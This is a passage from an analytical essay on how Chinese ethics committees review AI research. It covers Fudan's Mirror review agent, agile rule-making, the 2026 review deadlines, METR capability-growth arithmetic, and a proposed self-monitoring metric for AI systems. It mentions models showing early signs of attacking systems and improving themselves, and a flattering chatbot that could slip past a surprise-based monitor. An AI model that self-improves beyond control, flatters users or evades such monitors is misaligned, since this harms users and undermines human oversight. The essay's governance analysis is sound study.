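Cao and colleagues find that Chinese universities offer few general courses in research ethics, and that the available textbooks explain philosophy more than law or laboratory practice. They want the foundation to help with courses and to train the researchers it funds. Pan Jianhong and Yang Shanshan (2023), in *Promote ethical governance of science and technology with the practical mechanism of scientific community*, look to scientific societies for help. The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, for example, ran an online course on AI and ethics in 2021. Societies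 can also write standards, as the Chinese Society for Cell Biology did for the ethics review of human stem-cell research. A similar document for AI would give an inexperienced committee specific requirements to check.

Pan and Yang admit that the law does not define the societies' role and that the societies have weak capacity and little public influence. The societies enforce discipline mainly through reputation, since scientists can condemn and exclude a colleague who breaks the rules. This works less well against a company whose algorithm is a trade secret, because other scientists may never learn what the company did.

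Wang Fei (2023), in *德国科技伦理审查委员会的体系架构、工作机制及经验分析*, a study of German ethics committees, writes that the Opinions left open how to set up, run, register and supervise committees. Drawing on Germany's experience, Wang Fei favours more specialised committees for new technologies and close links between committees. The 2023 Measures have since settled membership and registration, but the state still only promotes and encourages certification, which would test whether a committee is any good.

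### What ethics research offers a reviewer

Better training depends on having useful material to teach, and Wang Shuo (2026), a doctoral student at Tsinghua University, questions whether Chinese scholars are producing it. *The Identity Dilemma in S&T Ethics Research* covers ethics research in general and does not examine review committees. Wang Shuo counted 7,103 articles on technology ethics and related subjects published in core Chinese journals by 2024. Journals published 1.48 times as many of these articles from 2019 to 2024 as in all earlier years.

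Most of this work is about what people ought to do, and Wang Shuo finds it too abstract to guide practice. In AI, the same principles keep reappearing with few concrete measures. Organisations around the world issued more than 200 sets of AI ethics guidelines between 2016 and 2022, but these may not be enough for a committee member to decide whether a particular risk is reasonable.

Wang Shuo therefore calls for surveys, case studies, analysis of social media and simulated experiments to show reviewers how people experience a technology. Chinese research on food-delivery riders, for example, has shown how they experience the algorithms that control their work. But evidence about attitudes cannot settle an ethical question. Wang Shuo cites a study of online reactions to the gene-edited babies, which found that some people thought it more important for China to be first than to follow international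 ethical standards. A committee could learn from this what the public might tolerate, but it would still have to decide whether the experiment was wrong.

The surveys that Wang Shuo lists mostly cover the public and students. A more direct test of review committees would give 20 of them the same project plan and compare their decisions. If half approved it and half refused, the standards would need work. The industry ministry's 2026 pilot programme may supply some of the material for such a test. It aims to build a database of ethics risk cases and develop more than five standards, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026).

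### Fudan University's review agent

In July 2025 Fudan University in Shanghai presented Mirror, an AI agent meant to help committees with ethics review. The university's philosophers, computer scientists and medical researchers built it together. Fudan's *AI-Empowered Technology Ethics Review* (2025) calls it the first of its kind in the world.

Mirror compares a project's documents with a collection of ethics rules. One part of the system regularly gathers new laws and policies from the internet, another arranges them by field and level, and a third picks out the rules that apply to the project. The last part goes through the documents section by section, labels the level of ethical risk and explains each finding with a reference to the original text. The system then produces a report for the human experts. The underlying model is small, with 8 billion parameters, and an institution can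 run the system on its own computers to keep confidential plans in-house.

Fudan University claims that the model is more accurate at ethics review than leading Chinese open-source models and advanced foreign closed ones. Its announcement does not name the rival models, describe the test or give scores. It also reports that ethics experts praised the model highly after trials at the university and its Zhongshan Hospital. That praise may not be independent, since the team's technical paper, *Mirror* (Ding, Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), lists the hospital's ethics committee among its affiliations. The developers released a second version in July 2026, according to Fudan University's *Ethics Review Agent System "Mirror" 2.0 Debuts at WAIC 2026* (2026).

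Such software is best suited to routine checks, such as detecting that a plan has no emergency procedure or cites an outdated rule. A committee short of time could use the hours saved to discuss harder questions. It could also sign the software's report without reading it, which would only speed up the formality that Zhao describes. Zhao wants reviewers to judge reasonableness, which is difficult to automate by matching rules because the rules do not settle what is reasonable. An applicant with access to the same software could also keep rewriting a plan until its risk label improved, without changing the project.

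## Whether ethics review can keep pace with AI

An ethics committee judges an AI system as it stands on the day of the meeting, but the system may be quite different a few months later. The Opinions' approach to fast-moving technology is agile governance, in which officials make rules quickly and keep revising them. The 2026 AI Measures add deadlines for reviews and intervals for follow-up checks. But even if a ministry updated its rules every few months, reviews could still be slow because each committee works through its projects one at a time.

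### Xue Lan's case for incomplete rules

Kaiser Kuo interviews Xue Lan in the Sinica Podcast's *Agile Governance* (2026) and introduces him as one of the architects of agile governance in Chinese policy. They spoke about AI governance in general at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian in June.

Xue says officials normally make rules by studying the problem, collecting evidence, looking for gaps and drafting a comprehensive text, which then goes to experts and interested parties and through the formal procedure. By the time they finish, AI has changed. Xue argues that regulators who want to be useful therefore have to move fast and accept that the rules will be neither comprehensive nor accurate on every point.

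Xue considers AI a special case for two reasons. New frontier models used to come out about every six months and now sometimes come out within weeks of each other. AI also affects almost every area of life, whereas biotechnology matters mainly in certain sectors.

He also wants regulators to stop seeing companies as enemies in a "cat and mouse game". Kuo's outline of the episode also includes light-touch tools. Cooperation helps because a company usually learns before any official that its system has started to behave differently. But reporting the change may cost the company money, so even a company with goodwill towards regulators has an incentive not to report it.

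Incomplete rules also make more work for ethics committees. If a ministry leaves a question open in order to publish quickly, in China the institution's own committee usually has to answer it when it comes up in a project. Publishing incomplete rules quickly therefore requires strong committees, but Zhao Jingwu considers much of the committees' work a formality.

Commentary by Xue on the Opinions is hard to find, but he discussed research ethics in *认识及应对新兴技术带来的伦理问题* (2021), a roundtable published the year before them. He argued that the traditional way of governing research ethics had broken down. It relied on a group of respected scientists, mostly in the West, who met, wrote a declaration and expected everyone to follow it.

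Gene editing had outgrown that system. According to Xue, the field produced 7 papers in 2012 and 2,750 in 2018, and had more than 36,000 authors in 92 countries. In a survey of these authors, 40% had never heard of the field's 60 or more declarations, and only 20% had really studied them. The response rate was low, so the survey figures are rough.

Xue said that AI had similar problems. If so, agile governance needs both speed and a good way to tell people what has changed, because researchers who missed 60 declarations would hardly keep up with rules that change every few months.

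### Liang Zheng's small steps and red lines

Liang Zheng gave a more detailed version to the journalist Wang Meihua (2026), in *当技术挑战伦理，治理如何跟上？*, an article of 24 July that also covers AI governance in general. Liang argued that when a new problem appears, the authorities should first check whether existing tools can deal with it, rather than clamp down at once. If so, they can enforce current rules and issue guidance. Courts can publish judicial interpretations for new kinds of lawsuit without waiting for complete legislation, which the technology might overtake anyway.

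Formal regulations come later, once officials know the problem well and opinions have converged. Liang gives the example of the rules on facial recognition, which followed thorough discussion. In the meantime, China's internet regulator has issued dozens of narrower norms on matters such as algorithms and labelling AI-made content. The national framework for AI safety governance has already reached version 2.0, and Liang thinks a third version may follow this year.

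For dangers that come from the technology itself, above all loss of control, Liang would reverse the order and restrict first. Some large models have this year shown early signs of finding security holes, attacking systems and improving themselves, and Liang sees no effective answer yet. Research that explains how the models work might provide one, but it could take a long time. Liang says aeroplanes also flew for decades before aerodynamics could explain why. Until then, Liang wants red lines like those for heritable gene editing, where the authorities close off an area and reopen it only when techniques and understanding have matured.

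Liang does not specify which AI work would be off limits. Gene editing has a fairly clear boundary, because children either can or cannot inherit a change. But AI self-improvement comes in degrees, and a model that cleans up its own training code is already doing a little of it. A red line for AI would therefore need a measurable limit as well as a named activity.

Liang also wants developers to settle responsibility at the design stage, according to how autonomous a system is. With driver assistance, the driver remains in charge, but at a high level of automation, the car and its driving system bear most of the responsibility. The same shift could happen within a single project if a committee approved a surgical robot as the surgeon's assistant and a later version operated largely alone. The committee's original findings on responsibility would then be out of date.

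In *Grasping the new characteristics of new sci-tech revolution*, two other Tsinghua scholars, Li Zhengfeng and Liu Yaoyao (2024), propose combining agile governance with preventive governance, which looks for ethical problems before they occur. They point out that many problems now arise during basic research and early development, when regulators have no product to react to. They recommend continual risk assessment and interdisciplinary review groups. Ethics committees are well placed to do preventive work because they see research plans before the work begins.

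### How long a review may take

The 2026 AI Measures, in the translation by Geopolitechs, set these limits:

| Step | Time limit | Flexibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First review | 30 days after the committee or service centre accepts the application | Longer for complex cases or missing papers, with no maximum |
| Appeal | Three working days to file; a new decision within seven working days if the grounds are sufficient | None stated |
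| Expert re-examination | 30 days after the authority receives the application | None stated |
| Emergency review | 72 hours, or 36 hours for the first review if expert re-examination follows | "Generally" |
| Follow-up check | Every 12 months, or every six months for projects on the re-examination list | "Generally" |

Except where the rules specify working days, these are calendar days. A project on the re-examination list can therefore spend 60 days in the two reviews, even without an extension. The whole process will take longer, because the first 30 days begin only when the committee accepts the application, the institution has to prepare a second application after the first review, and the committee makes a final decision after the experts report. The rules set no deadline for accepting the application or for the final decision.

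Partners in a joint project can save time by recognising each other's reviews. The emergency procedure is for situations such as public emergencies, so a company that wants to launch before a competitor would presumably not qualify. If new models sometimes appear within weeks, as Xue says, a developer could have a better model ready before the experts finish reviewing the old one.

### What can change between checks

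The evaluation nonprofit METR tracks the speed of AI progress with a measure it calls the time horizon. This is the length of task, counted in the time a skilled person needs for it, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the update found some capabilities still growing exponentially. At a doubling every four months, time horizons grow by a factor of 2^(t/4) in t months. Applied to the Chinese time limits, the formula gives the following results, which are the author's arithmetic and not METR's:

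- **Two months**, roughly the limit for both reviews of a listed project: about 1.4 times.
- **Six months**, the follow-up interval for listed projects: about 3 times.
- **Twelve months**, the interval for other projects: 8 times.

The growth rate of METR's time horizon seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the doubling time of four months were wrong by 10%, the horizon would still grow about 7- to 10-fold in a year.

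An eightfold increase is harder to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

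A time horizon does not measure ethical risk. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, unlike most real work, which depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. Progress is uneven. In METR's latest tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. That result is also a reason to be careful about using software to speed up ethics review.

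A project's risk and its model's capability can change independently. A program that sorts scientific papers stays harmless if a stronger model does the sorting. A companion chatbot for adults becomes much riskier if the company offers it to children, even if the model stays the same. Advances in other companies' models also don't make a project more capable if it keeps the same model all year. The METR figures therefore matter most for projects that keep replacing their underlying model, as many products built on commercial AI services can.

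The rules also cover changes in risk between scheduled follow-ups. Under Article 17, the person in charge of a project must promptly identify and report changes in its ethical risks, such as a dangerous new ability, even if the next follow-up is six months away. The committee can suspend or end the work. If the risks of a listed project change significantly, Article 25 requires both a new ethics review and a new expert re-examination.

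When an approved AI project changes, the project leader has to notice the change, recognise it as an ethical matter and report it, even though reporting it could stop the work. Zhou Weijia and colleagues doubted that researchers would reliably report high-risk projects, and a gradual change in an approved project is easier to overlook. The rules also do not define a "significant" change. If a company replaces its model with one that can handle far longer tasks, it could call this a routine update and expect a simplified review at the next check. The authorities could close this gap by listing a new underlying model among the changes that institutions must always report.

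### Does faster rule-making speed up review?

Agile rule-making can speed up individual reviews in some ways. If 50 committees are struggling with the same question about chatbots for children, one page of official guidance could save them all time. The industry and science ministries can also adjust the re-examination list under Article 21, adding activities that pose new dangers and removing those that have turned out to be safe.

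But adding a type of work to the list does not by itself send projects that a committee has already approved back for review. The 2026 AI Measures contain no rule for such projects, and the committee might not look at them again for months. Guidance also cannot replace the work of reading a plan, questioning the people who wrote it and deciding whether its particular risks are reasonable.

Du Yanyong argues that ethical governance is more flexible and agile than legal governance, in the introduction to a group of articles on AI ethics that Du planned and that begins with Xia's *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. This is true of voluntary principles, which a company can rewrite quickly. It is less so of ethics review under the 2026 AI Measures, because China has made ethics more binding, with required documents, minimum attendance and penalties.

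Even the rule-making has not been especially fast. The Opinions called for agile governance in March 2022, but review rules specific to AI followed four years later. Liang could fairly reply that the 2023 Measures and dozens of narrower AI norms came in between.

### Ma Jie's proposal for continuous review

Ma Jie of Suzhou University of Science and Technology argues in *Research on Adaptive Mechanisms of Ethical Review of Science and Technology* (2026) that the usual review procedure, which grew out of biomedical research, applies fixed principles to a project once, often as a checklist. She wants committees to keep revising their judgements as the technology develops. Her article covers review in all fields and does not discuss the Opinions or the 2026 AI Measures.

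Ma's method is reflective equilibrium, which the American philosopher John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice*. A person compares general principles with considered judgements about particular cases, meaning judgements made calmly and without bias or self-interest. When the two conflict, the person can revise either, and keeps adjusting them until they fit together. Ma uses Norman Daniels's wider version, which adds background theories from science, law and philosophy.

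One of Ma's examples concerns personal data. Under the usual rule, a company that removes the names from its records has no further duties. Suppose that a committee approves a project on this basis, and a buyer later combines the records with other data and identifies the patients:

- **The particular judgement** is that the patients have suffered a wrong.
- **The principle** is that anyone may share data without names.
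- **The background theory**, from computer science, is that combining datasets can reveal who people are.

The principle, the scientific finding and the committee's objection are inconsistent. The committee could resolve this by changing the principle so that a company's duties last for as long as the data circulates. If scientists had found instead that nobody could identify the patients, the committee might have kept the principle and dropped its objection.

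Ma wants the background theories to rest partly on judgements about other subjects, so that they do not simply repeat the committee's first reaction. Support for strict limits on heritable gene editing, for example, could come from views on fair education or on what people owe to future generations.

Ma proposes a review in three stages. The committee first agrees on principles for the project. It then collects evidence on technical performance, ethical compliance and public acceptance while people use the technology. If the results and the principles diverge, the committee revises one or the other and the cycle begins again. Ma also proposes that a new round start automatically when key indicators cross preset thresholds.

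The automatic trigger is the most useful part of the proposal for AI. Under the 2026 AI Measures, an early review depends largely on the project leader's report, whereas a threshold could trigger one even if the leader chose not to report. For example, a committee might reopen a case when complaints double. But Ma does not give any thresholds or say who would set them. The company would also control much of the data, so someone independent would have to check it.

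Revising principles in both directions creates the risk that, as people get used to cameras, a committee could lower its idea of how much privacy they may reasonably expect. Duan Weiwen's view of ethical norms as provisional has the same weakness. Ma guards against it by holding that no benefit can outweigh human dignity and basic rights. This helps in extreme cases, but people often disagree about whether facial recognition violates dignity at all.

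Continuous review would also take far more time. Ma wants engineers, ethicists, lawyers, social scientists and members of the public to debate each case, with a full record of their reasons. Committees that are already too busy to read applications properly could do this for only a few projects, so it makes most sense for those on the re-examination list.

### Fudan's study of superintelligence

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, make a similar criticism of review from a more speculative starting point. Their Fudan University report is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far surpasses people in important abilities. Duan was one of its expert advisers but was not on the writing team, so the report is not evidence of Duan's views.

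Yang and colleagues see advantages in reviewing an AI system at every stage of its life, from design to use. But they warn that these reviews can become "superficial paper compliance", consisting mainly of assessment reports and audit records. Dividing a system's life into neat stages also makes it hard to deal with products that developers constantly update or that people move from one setting to another. They mention the 2026 AI Measures as a reason practical work on AI ethics has become more urgent, but do not examine the review deadlines.

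They argue that some risks build slowly through the relationship between a person and a machine. Their main case is an American man who formed an emotional bond with Google's chatbot Gemini and died by suicide. His father then sued the company. A committee that reads a plan before launch cannot observe a relationship that develops over weeks of conversation. To explain why timing matters, the report retells an ancient Chinese story about a physician who warns a duke that he is ill while the illness is still in the skin. The duke ignores him until it reaches the marrow and nobody can cure it.

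Yang and colleagues propose that AI systems monitor themselves for ethical problems. For each piece of a conversation, the system would subtract a reference model's prediction error from its current model's error, then add up the differences. The total is F = Σ[L_current(x) − L_reference(x)], where L is the prediction error on a piece of text x. If F exceeded a limit set by people, the system would stop acting on its own. A second program would describe the conflict in plain language, and a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public would decide.

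This would be much faster than a check every six or twelve months, but F measures surprise, which is a poor guide to ethics. A chatbot that flatters a lonely user every evening may produce entirely predictable text, so F could stay low while the harm grows. The report's target is to catch more than 90% of ethical conflicts, but checking whether the system had met it would require someone to find the conflicts it missed.

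The human committee could also become a bottleneck. If a service handled 10 million conversations a day and the monitor stopped one in 10,000, the committee would receive 1,000 cases daily. It would have to ignore most of them or use software to select which ones people should see.
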